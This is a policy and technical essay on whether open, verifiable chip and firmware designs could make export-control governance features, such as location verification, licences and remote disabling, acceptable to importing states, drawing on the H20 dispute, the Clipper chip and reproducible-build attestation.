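# Open and verifiable hardware designs as a way to make governance features in exported chips acceptable

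## Governance features for exported chips, and the steps from design to silicon

AI chips are processors for training and running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the United States restricts their sale to more than a dozen countries, chiefly China. These restrictions control the sale, but once a chip has crossed the border, the exporting state (the state whose law governs the sale) has few ways to tell where it has gone, and many have gone to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

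One response is to move part of the control into the hardware. A governance feature is a function in or attached to a chip that reports, proves or restricts where or how someone uses the chip. Some designs, such as the flexHEG proposal, leave the AI chip unchanged and put a separate processor between it and the outside world. The importing state, where the buyer installs and runs the chip, may see a governance feature as a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control that a foreign government could use for undisclosed purposes. Some researchers answer that the designs should be open, so that the buyer's own experts can read them and inspect the hardware. How well this addresses the concern depends on what the features do, who controls them, and how much the buyer can establish about the delivered hardware from a published design.

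### What the features do and who would control them

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts export checks by whether they concern a chip's location, its user or its use. Checks on the user rely largely on company records. The features that engineers can build into a chip mostly help check its location and use, and some also impose restrictions.

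Location verification is the governance feature closest to deployment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its unique private key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round-trip time of *t* milliseconds over fibre means the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away, or 500 kilometres for a five-millisecond reply. Using several servers narrows the chip's location to the area within range of all of them. Because internet routes are indirect and traffic queues, operators estimate distance from typical delays, which is less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)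 gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but of little use near a border.

A dishonest owner can slow the replies, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and a regulator may then assume the worst. A fast private line is a bigger threat to the scheme because it beats the typical delay and makes the chip look closer to the server than it is. A stolen key is the most serious threat, since anyone who extracts the chip's private key can load it into another device and answer from anywhere. Whoever runs the servers and keeps the register of keys controls the scheme. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, stresses that the software would reveal nothing about the models, data or computations on a chip. That is a fair account of the function as its supporters describe it, but a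 buyer would still want to know that the code on the chip performs only that function.

In ordinary chip security, attestation is a chip's signed report of the firmware it is running, meaning the low-level code that starts and controls it. Workload attestation extends the report to the job itself. The simplest version signs a count of something like clock cycles, so that a regulator can confirm how much computing a particular chip has done. A more ambitious version classifies the job, for instance as AI training or something else, from patterns in how the chips work and communicate. The most ambitious would confirm particular facts about a model or its training data, such as whether the developer ran a required safety test, without showing the regulator the model. O'Gara and colleagues note that owners could undermine these checks by padding a job with irrelevant work or splitting it among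 several data centres. The three versions would require the importing state to accept very different levels of access. A cycle counter reveals almost nothing about the customer. The last version requires code with access to the customer's model and data, along with an assurance that only the agreed answer is disclosed, and whoever approves that code decides what the report contains.

Expiring licences restrict how much a chip can be used. Each licence is a small signed file that permits a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new one. The chip needs a meter, a way to slow itself down, and the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter. The signature prevents forgery, a serial number that only increases prevents the owner from using one licence twice, and a device number ties each licence to one chip. These techniques are familiar,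 and Intel already sells licences that unlock functions in some of its processors. The issuer has a good deal of power because it holds the private key and can stop the chip by issuing no more licences. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of licences that several parties issue together. They also describe a related restriction, a cap on how many chips may connect to one another, which would allow small jobs but block large training runs until a regulator or other trusted body raised the cap.

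Remote disabling is the bluntest of the features. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats it as a possible later step, in which regulators who find a chip in a forbidden place lock it or throttle some of its functions. In another variant, the chip determines its own position and restricts itself. A data centre cut off from the internet could escape a remote command, whereas an expiring licence works offline. The RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advises caution with any checking mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of it.

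Governance features have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. They therefore have to keep at least one secret, the private key, from the owner. The design of the circuit that guards the key can be open to buyers, but the key itself has to stay hidden.

### The Chip Security Act and the case for location checks

American law does not yet require governance features in exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its first version would have required makers to include "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

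The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that defines the required mechanism broadly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes wording that allows software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and counts periodic audits at the customer's site. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. That clause does not require a way to switch a chip off, and Commerce could satisfy it without changing the silicon. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because owners who can predict an inspection can move incriminating equipment before it.

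In the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, that they could certainly do the tracking. Foster said in November that they had told him this in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

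By then the Senate was considering adding the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. The final text was still to come, so the exact duties could change. At a hearing of Scott's committee the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) recounts in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

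On 30 November, without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Neoclouds are newer firms whose business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no starting date, but the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Location checks are therefore arriving on chips already in use, and buyers will first ask more about the code than about the circuits.

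The fullest assessment of this technique is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. Timed challenges of the kind described above, with in-person visits to follow up suspicious results, rank ahead of other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. In a companion comparison, CSET finds the timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. Overall, it concludes that a system is affordable at a "non-trivial cost" and would generate leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers, but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

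Those findings support location verification as a tool for investigating export violations, but not as a reliable way to prevent them. CSET recommends that a third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, certify that party. An importing state would therefore have to trust an operator approved by the exporting state.

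### Why buyers suspect foreign hardware

The suspicion has a documented history. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, gave journalists a large collection of its internal documents. That December the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that an NSA unit diverted computer equipment on its way to chosen targets, added software or hardware that gave the agency access, and sent it on. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document in which an NSA manager described the same practice with network equipment, and a photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Because the equipment was altered after it left the manufacturer, even an honest manufacturer could not have vouched for what arrived. More recently, OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI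 chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relays a 2025 report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments under investigation. The trackers were in the cargo, not the chips, but they did little to reassure anyone. In the same summer China accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its H20 chip, which the company denied.

### From instruction set to working chip

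Interception in the post is only the last of many opportunities to tamper with a chip. A chip changes hands and form several times before it reaches a customer, and at each change of form someone could add a function that the buyer does not know about.

Processor design begins with an instruction set, the list of commands that the processor understands. Companies such as Intel and Arm own theirs, while anyone may use RISC-V without a licence fee. An instruction set is a document with no circuits, so it cannot itself contain an implant, a malicious change to the hardware (often called a "hardware Trojan" in the technical literature). But a designer can still build a processor that also responds to commands missing from the list.

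Engineers then write the source design, a human-readable description of the chip's logic that looks like computer code. Most companies buy some of it from other firms as ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers. This is the easiest stage at which to add an implant, and a dishonest employee or supplier might need only a few lines. Those lines could compare incoming data with one secret 64-bit number and switch off the memory protection when they match. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one. Someone reading the source design could find the implant in an afternoon if they knew where to look, which is the best argument for publishing the design.

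Software next translates the source design into a network of standard cells, which are ready-made small circuits such as inverters, and then places and wires them. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. A line of the source design that adds two numbers becomes thousands of shapes among billions, so people can't read the layout the way they read the source. Someone could add an implant that appears nowhere in the source design by tampering with the translation software or the cell library, and an employee could do the same by editing the layout before it leaves the company.

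The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by others. The foundry or a specialist supplier uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates that a machine uses to project each layer onto a disc of silicon. Advanced chips have up to a hundred layers. The customer sees less of this stage than of any other. A saboteur could alter a mask or change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, but making a useful change is hard because the foundry normally receives the shapes without the source design, so the saboteur would first have to work out what the shapes do.

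During packaging, workers, often at another company, cut the disc into chips, mount each chip beside its memory and enclose them together. They could substitute a chip or add one. The finished package then goes onto a circuit board with power regulators, network parts and other chips, any of which might have a hidden function.

The last step is firmware. When the chip starts, its root of trust, a small circuit with a little code, checks all the other firmware and accepts only what carries a valid signature. The manufacturer makes that signature with a signing key that it keeps secret. The manufacturer can replace firmware after delivery, unlike anything produced in the earlier steps, and this matters a great deal to an importing state. A buyer may inspect a chip for months, find nothing, and then install a harmful update. A government that wanted hidden access to exported chips and could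 pressure the holder of the signing key would have little reason to alter the masks.

### Open and verifiable

A design is open if outsiders can read it, and a chip is verifiable for its buyer if someone can show that the delivered chip matches the design. Publishing a design does not make the chip verifiable, because the manufacturer could ship something else. Nor does the design have to be public for a chip to be verifiable, since inspectors bound to secrecy could compare the two. Most writing on governance features uses "verification" for the exporting state's check on the chip's owner, whereas the importing state needs a check on the maker and everyone who handled the chip afterwards. The two meanings are easily confused.

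Baker and colleagues describe what such a check would involve for agreements between rival states, where neither side trusts the other's suppliers. They name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems for any feature built into an AI chip. For every layer of the technology, from circuits to software, they call for disclosing the design, authenticating it, testing it for flaws, and fixing what the tests find.

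Open designs provide the disclosure step. Authentication then confirms that the actual firmware or circuits match the disclosed design. For firmware, this can be done by comparing digital fingerprints. For circuits, it means stripping a sample of chips layer by layer, scanning them and comparing the scans with the source design, a comparison that Baker and colleagues list among the research problems still to solve. Testing for flaws comes after authentication because a chip can match its design exactly and still have the design's flaws, including deliberate weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes. Baker and colleagues also want highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for the security parts of AI chips. Many parties could share the work of reading and testing these designs, but chip makers would have to adopt them.

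The importing state depends most on others when fixing a flaw. Whoever holds the signing key must sign a firmware fix, and the inspectors have to examine the new version because it changes the code they have just authenticated. A flaw in the circuits may be impossible to repair, in which case the owner has to replace the chip.

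## What importing states object to, and which objections openness could answer

The argument that openness can make governance features acceptable abroad has four premises.

1. The importing state objects to functions that it cannot see.
2. A published design lets the importing state see them.
3. Someone can show that the delivered chips match that design.
4. Publishing the design does not defeat the feature's purpose.

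The argument works only if all four premises are true. If buyers object to something other than hidden functions, even a perfectly documented chip will not change their minds. The argument also fails if their experts cannot understand the design, if the factory may have built something else, or if smugglers can use the published design to get round the location check. Arguments that need several premises to be true are weaker than they look. Someone who gave each of these four a four-in-five chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should put the chance of all four at about 41 per cent.

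Premises 2 to 4 are mostly about engineering, but premise 1 is about what governments want, and governments do not always give their real reasons.

### Three kinds of objection

People use the word "backdoor" for several different complaints about foreign chips. In the strict sense, buyers fear that a chip has functions the seller has not disclosed, such as copying data out or obeying a secret command. Evidence about the chip can settle this complaint because it stems from buyers not knowing what the chip does.

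A buyer may also object to a declared function. Suppose the seller says that a chip will report its location every week, and the buyer does not want a foreign regulator to have that information. More documentation will not help, because the buyer already understands the function. To meet the objection, the exporting state would have to drop the function, narrow it or give up some control over it.

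Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate objection, which would apply even to a chip with no governance features. The exporting state can stop sales, the supplier can withhold updates and spare parts, and either can change the terms. Buyers faced two such changes in November 2026. Early in the month, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Neither measure changed the chips' hardware or firmware, so inspecting a chip could not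 have warned the buyers.

### A chip with a published off-switch

A thought experiment separates the three objections. Suppose an exporting state allows the sale of a chip with a published off-switch, a small circuit that stops the chip when it receives a message signed with the exporter's private key. Suppose also that the importing state's own engineers have read the whole design, examined the chips by an undisputed method, and proved that the chips contain no other function of this kind.

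Open, verifiable designs answer the objection that a chip may have hidden functions. But if the design includes a remote off-switch, the importing state knows for certain that a foreign government can shut down its data centres at will. This may make the chip harder to buy than if the off-switch were only suspected, because a minister would have to explain to parliament why hospitals should run on such chips. The country also still depends on the exporter for its next generation of chips.

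*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that governance features need no secret monitoring or backdoors. It proposes an openly declared operating licence that would expire unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed it. The security module that enforces the licence would also require valid, up-to-date firmware, so owners would have to install security fixes. CNAS presents this as more precise than sweeping export bans, which hurt American companies and alienate partner countries.

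For an importing state, the operating licence is in some ways worse than the off-switch, because it lapses unless the issuer acts to renew it. A diplomatic quarrel or a lost key would be enough to stop the chips. Compulsory updates also undo the engineers' proof, because the owner could not refuse new firmware while the engineers examined it. CNAS points out that governments would not have to use these features immediately, and could use them later to respond quickly to new threats. That flexibility is attractive in Washington, but the buyer could not tell from any design document how the features would be used in future.

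Openness still has some value where the function is declared, because it shows both sides exactly what they are negotiating over. If the published code for a location check sends only a signed reply, the importing state can agree to that and refuse anything more. It may also accept an off-switch that needs signatures from two governments while rejecting one that needs only the exporter's. Publication lets the importing state check that the chip complies with such terms, but the state must first negotiate them.

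### The H20 dispute

China's dispute with Nvidia in the summer of 2025 began with a stated objection to hidden functions in chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip, to comply with American export rules, but the US government blocked its export in April 2025 before allowing it again in July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign chips might contain backdoors placed during design or manufacture, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

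The regulator told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said it was acting because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were already mature. The notice described no flaw found in an H20, and the suspicion of a hidden function grew out of one that American politicians were publicly proposing. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, considers it new that the regulator acted mainly because of location checks that the United States was then considering, including those in the Chip Security Act.

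The serious threat to Nvidia after its summons was a formal cybersecurity review. When the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it. The summons itself was not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that could have followed were at most 500,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a company of Nvidia's size.

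Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and on 5 August published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its main argument is that any built-in control is a single point of failure that hostile hackers would exploit, and it compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The argument applies to a declared off-switch as much as a secret one. Nvidia did defend optional software that the customer controls, such as tools for diagnostics and monitoring. That distinction is weaker now that the company plans to make its own fleet-monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

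Chinese commentators quickly noticed that the reply contained no technical evidence. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* summarises their reactions, as reported by a Taiwanese news agency. Guo Tao, an AI expert, said that the closed design kept outsiders from checking the chip and that a company's promises could not satisfy a national security review. He thought Nvidia might have to open its technical documents to independent auditors. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that trust would require technical audits, code reviews or verification by a third party.

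Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* quotes a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanding "convincing security proofs". The piece carried much less authority than a statement from the leadership, which many foreign outlets took it for. China Media Project points out that it never appeared in the printed newspaper and went out on a WeChat account, in a chatty style and under a young editor's name. These reactions are still good evidence for premise 1, because people in the importing state were asking for nearly everything that an open and verifiable design is supposed to provide.

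### What China did about the chips

Beijing's later decisions fit the objection to dependence better. Within two weeks of the summons, news emerged that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the same regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D workstation chip and cancel their orders. Several of them had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

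The restrictions then spread well beyond the chip that prompted the complaint. Global Trade Alert's *China ban on the purchase of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chips* (2025) lists a reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, from November 2025, and limits on a gaming chip from May 2026. The data-centre ban applied to all foreign AI chips, whether or not anyone had accused their makers of hiding something.

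The most telling case is the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. The US government cleared ten companies to buy it, but the Chinese government held the chips back. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026, under case-by-case import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Officials had reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers for training models but should prioritise Chinese processors for running them.

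On 17 November Nvidia told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow. Orders have passed ten million, while planned production is six million over the next year or two, according to 정 (*中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, 2026).

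If Beijing feared hidden functions above all, it would be unlikely to admit H200s for training, which exposes a company's most valuable models to the hardware. It more likely wants to import what Chinese makers cannot yet supply and keep the rest of the market for them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) offers four explanations for the exclusion of American chips, none of which involves hidden functions. In its account, Chinese officials will accept weaker AI models for some years to build a domestic chip industry, much as they kept Visa and Mastercard out while the Chinese payment network UnionPay grew. They learned from Washington's reversals over the H20 that it can ban a chip it has permitted. They also think Chinese developers can manage with domestic chips, and they care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. Brookings infers these motives from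 conduct, and its statement that China had bought no H200s is out of date, but the small quantities Beijing has since let in do not contradict its account.

Fear of foreign control may still be part of Beijing's motive. An import quota limits how much of the country's computing a remote command could stop, and the 2025 notices were strictest for work in which a backdoor would do the most damage. But if Nvidia had published the H20's design that August and a Chinese laboratory had confirmed that the chips matched it, the regulator would have lost its stated ground for complaint, and all the reasons that Brookings lists would still have applied.

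Official statements have shifted in the same direction. When the US Senate took up three chip measures for the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November a foreign ministry spokesman called the new licensing rule for five countries economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Xinhua reported. Both objections are to powers that Washington exercises openly.

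### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried before to sell a chip with a declared means of government access. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in two, depositing one half with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other with a branch of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. The administration disclosed all of this and kept only the cipher, an algorithm called Skipjack, secret.

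Skipjack was a secret cipher from an intelligence agency, the NSA, and this invited the suspicion that the agency had weakened it. The government therefore asked five outside experts to examine it. Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut through Skipjack, and that its strength did not depend on its secrecy. They also estimated how long it would withstand an attacker who tried every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES, the standard cipher of the day, were 56, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before trying all of Skipjack's keys cost as little as trying all of DES's did in 1993. Their judgement has held up. After the NSA declassified the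 cipher in 1998, academic cryptographers broke slightly shortened versions but not the full one.

The product failed despite the favourable review. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry objected to the government's access to the keys, which the review had not addressed and the administration had never denied. AT&T built the chip into a telephone security device, but the federal government bought most of those it sold, and the scheme ended within a few years. Foreign customers had even less reason to want the chip, since two American agencies would have held the keys to their conversations. CSIS says European and Asian companies advertised rival products on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and American firms lost business and reputation.

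The chip also had technical flaws. Nvidia's August 2025 post cites them as an argument against built-in controls, describing them as openings for malicious tampering, but the best-known flaw helped the chip's users escape surveillance. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block against forgery. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user then had strong encryption without government access. The five experts had reviewed only the cipher, so their report gave no warning of this flaw.

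Clipper is an imperfect test of the off-switch argument. Its cipher, Skipjack, stayed secret throughout, and the government picked the people who saw it, so some distrust of hidden functions remained. Nobody knows how much opposition publishing the cipher would have removed. Private customers could also use free encryption software or go without encryption, while few countries that want to train large AI models today have such easy alternatives.

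### Other importing states

CSIS expects that built-in controls would drive other buyers away too. It argues that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers that leave them more independent, and that chip makers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain simply by seeming less entangled in American policy. The closest precedent it cites is the American F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly because of US control through its software and partly because of cost and a wish for strategic autonomy. These countries object to dependence and to control they already know about, and publishing a design would remove neither. CSIS is forecasting how AI chip buyers will react, and it cites no buyer in the Gulf, India, Malaysia or the European Union that has turned down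 a chip because of a tracking feature.

Some of these states have accepted considerable oversight to keep receiving the chips. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the re-export and transshipment of American AI chips, which made its own officials responsible for the check. In November 2025, the United States approved large sales of Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met American security and reporting requirements. But these arrangements govern the owner's conduct, so we cannot infer from them how the same governments would react to a new function inside the chip.

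Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories before selling in the country. The rule grew out of worries about Chinese spying. Cameras are far simpler than AI chips, but as premise 1 predicts, a state suspicious of foreign hardware asked to inspect it and let in the products that passed.

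Companies that make location technology take the opposite view to CSIS. In June 2026 GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told leaders in Congress that more reliable verification would bring faster export approvals, access to more markets and larger chip deals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), relaying a report by NBC. The three companies acknowledged that they would profit, but their claim is plausible for a data-centre owner in Malaysia or Brazil who now waits for an American licence, if a location check would shorten the wait.

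Quotas and licensing requirements can also drive buyers away. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a rule that sorted the world into allies, countries of concern and a large middle group facing quotas and licences. Some analysts warned that the middle group would eventually turn to Chinese chips. According to Brookings, the Trump administration repealed the rule that May, saying it had weakened diplomatic relationships. For now, Chinese chips are not an easy alternative. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could barely meet demand at home, according to 정. Buyers who accept an American tracking feature this year may therefore be doing so only because they have no alternative, and CSIS's forecast will be easier to test fairly when rival chips are plentiful.

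CSIS recommends that NIST lead an independent review, with industry and allied governments, before Congress requires any feature in the chips. The review could catch bad engineering, but it may not reassure foreign buyers, because NIST was one of the two agencies chosen to hold the Clipper keys. A review that the importing state's own experts could repeat from published material would be more reassuring.

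Premise 1 is therefore true of some buyers and some uses, but it explains little of China's policy in late 2026. It better fits a state that plans to keep buying American chips and has accepted that the US government will want to know where they are, but worries about what else the location software might be doing. A published design could change that state's decision, provided its experts can use the design to learn what the software on their own chips does.

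## Open-source firmware and what it lets an importing state check

Programmers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the chip executes. Even if a seller publishes the source, it delivers the binary, so an importing state's experts could be reading code that their chips do not run. They can learn about a running chip from the source only if five conditions hold. The source must be complete, and anyone must be able to rebuild exactly the same binary from it. The chip must check the binary's signature when it starts, and must report which binary it is running. Finally, no unpublished code may run beneath the firmware, where it could falsify the report.

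### Rebuilding the same binary

A firmware release can easily be incomplete in small ways. Firmware usually combines code from several suppliers, and a closed part that shares memory with the open parts can alter what they do. A seller may also publish the code without the tools and settings outsiders need to compile it into a binary.

Engineers compare binaries by their fingerprints. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives an entirely different number. One common formula, SHA-384, produces a 384-bit fingerprint, usually written as 96 characters. A supplier would need about 2¹⁹² attempts, a 58-digit number, to make a harmless and a harmful version with the same fingerprint, so in practice two files with the same fingerprint can be treated as identical.

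Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different binaries, because the build tools record the date or the computer's name, or process the files in a different order. The usual remedy is a reproducible build. In a University of Cambridge report, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues describe this as making the build process perfectly deterministic, so that the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical binary.

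Engineers can learn very little from a mismatched fingerprint alone. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide to open firmware for personal computers, gives the example of a laptop release whose fingerprint differs from that of the rebuilt version. Engineers then have to compare the two binaries piece by piece to find out whether they differ only in the maker's signature, which no outsider can reproduce, or whether the release contains a hidden function. British evaluators had similar trouble matching Huawei's source code to the binaries in its network equipment.

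Reproducible firmware already exists. Coreboot is open start-up firmware for personal computers and servers. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project regularly compiles it twice, changing details such as the computer's name between the two runs. On 9 November 2026, all 151 coreboot images it built were identical across the two runs. A commercial example is Intel's *TDX Module*, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the other software on a server. Intel publishes the module's source so that users can rebuild the official binary, provided they follow the instructions for that release exactly.

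Published source protects users only if someone keeps the build reproducible, which takes continuing work, and checks the binary against the fingerprint that the servers report. When a customer asked Google to publish its own virtual-machine firmware in reproducible form, someone replied on the company's forum, Google Cloud Community, that any success might not last, because updates to the underlying shared code or the build tools can bring back differences between builds. The respondent had also not yet tried to match Intel's published binary to the reported fingerprint.

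Even a perfect match leaves the compiler unexamined. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He compiled this version once, then deleted the changes from the source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but every new compiler inherited the changes and added the hidden password to every password program it compiled.

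A reproducible build does not expose this trick, because two laboratories that use the same corrupted compiler will produce the same corrupted binary. The known defence is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of independent origin, use the result to compile that source again, and compare the outcome with the suspect binary. If the two are identical, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in the same way to hide the trick. An importing state that distrusts the exporter's tools can run this check with a second compiler it chooses itself.

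### Following one release onto a chip

A matching binary on an engineer's computer does not show what the chip is running. Attestation and secure boot, the signature check at start-up, provide that link. A presentation at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source conference in Brussels, explained that attestation without reproducible builds shows only that the firmware is authentic. Any trusted supplier could give the customer the fingerprint of a malicious binary as the correct value, and the customer's check would succeed.

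One example is Caliptra, an open root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. The steps below follow the July 2025 revision of its specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project.

1. The importing state's engineers pick an official release and read its source. The Caliptra developer swenson (2026) describes, in *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py*, a table that lists every official release with its version, the exact revision of the source and its fingerprints.
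2. They compile that revision and compute the SHA-384 fingerprint of each of its two parts, a small first stage and the main firmware. The table gives fingerprints for the parts and not for the signed package around them, so an outsider with a reproducible build does not need the maker's signature to get a match.
3. The chip starts. Its first instructions come from permanent memory (ROM), which the foundry fixes during manufacture. The ROM code receives the firmware package, hashes the maker's public keys inside it and compares the result with a value burned into the chip's fuses. If the two differ, the start-up fails, according to CHIPS Alliance's notes on the ROM. If they agree, the ROM code uses the keys to check the signature.
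4. The ROM code computes the first stage's fingerprint, h(F₁), and mixes it with a secret s₀ unique to the chip and a record d of its security state, such as whether debugging is on. In symbols, s₁ = HMAC(s₀, h(F₁), d), where HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. It derives a signing key from s₁ and issues a certificate that ties this key to h(F₁). The first stage does the same for the main firmware, s₂ = HMAC(s₁, h(F₂)), without passing on s₁.
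5. The engineers send the chip a fresh random number. The main firmware signs it and returns the certificates, and the engineers compare the fingerprints in them with those from step 2.

If the fingerprints match, the chip is running the code that the engineers read. Changing one instruction of the main firmware would change h(F₂), which would change s₂ and, in turn, the signing key, so altered firmware could not pass as the original. But a match shows only what the chip was running at the time of the report. Caliptra accepts updates without a restart, so the engineers have to keep requesting new reports, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing so at random times.

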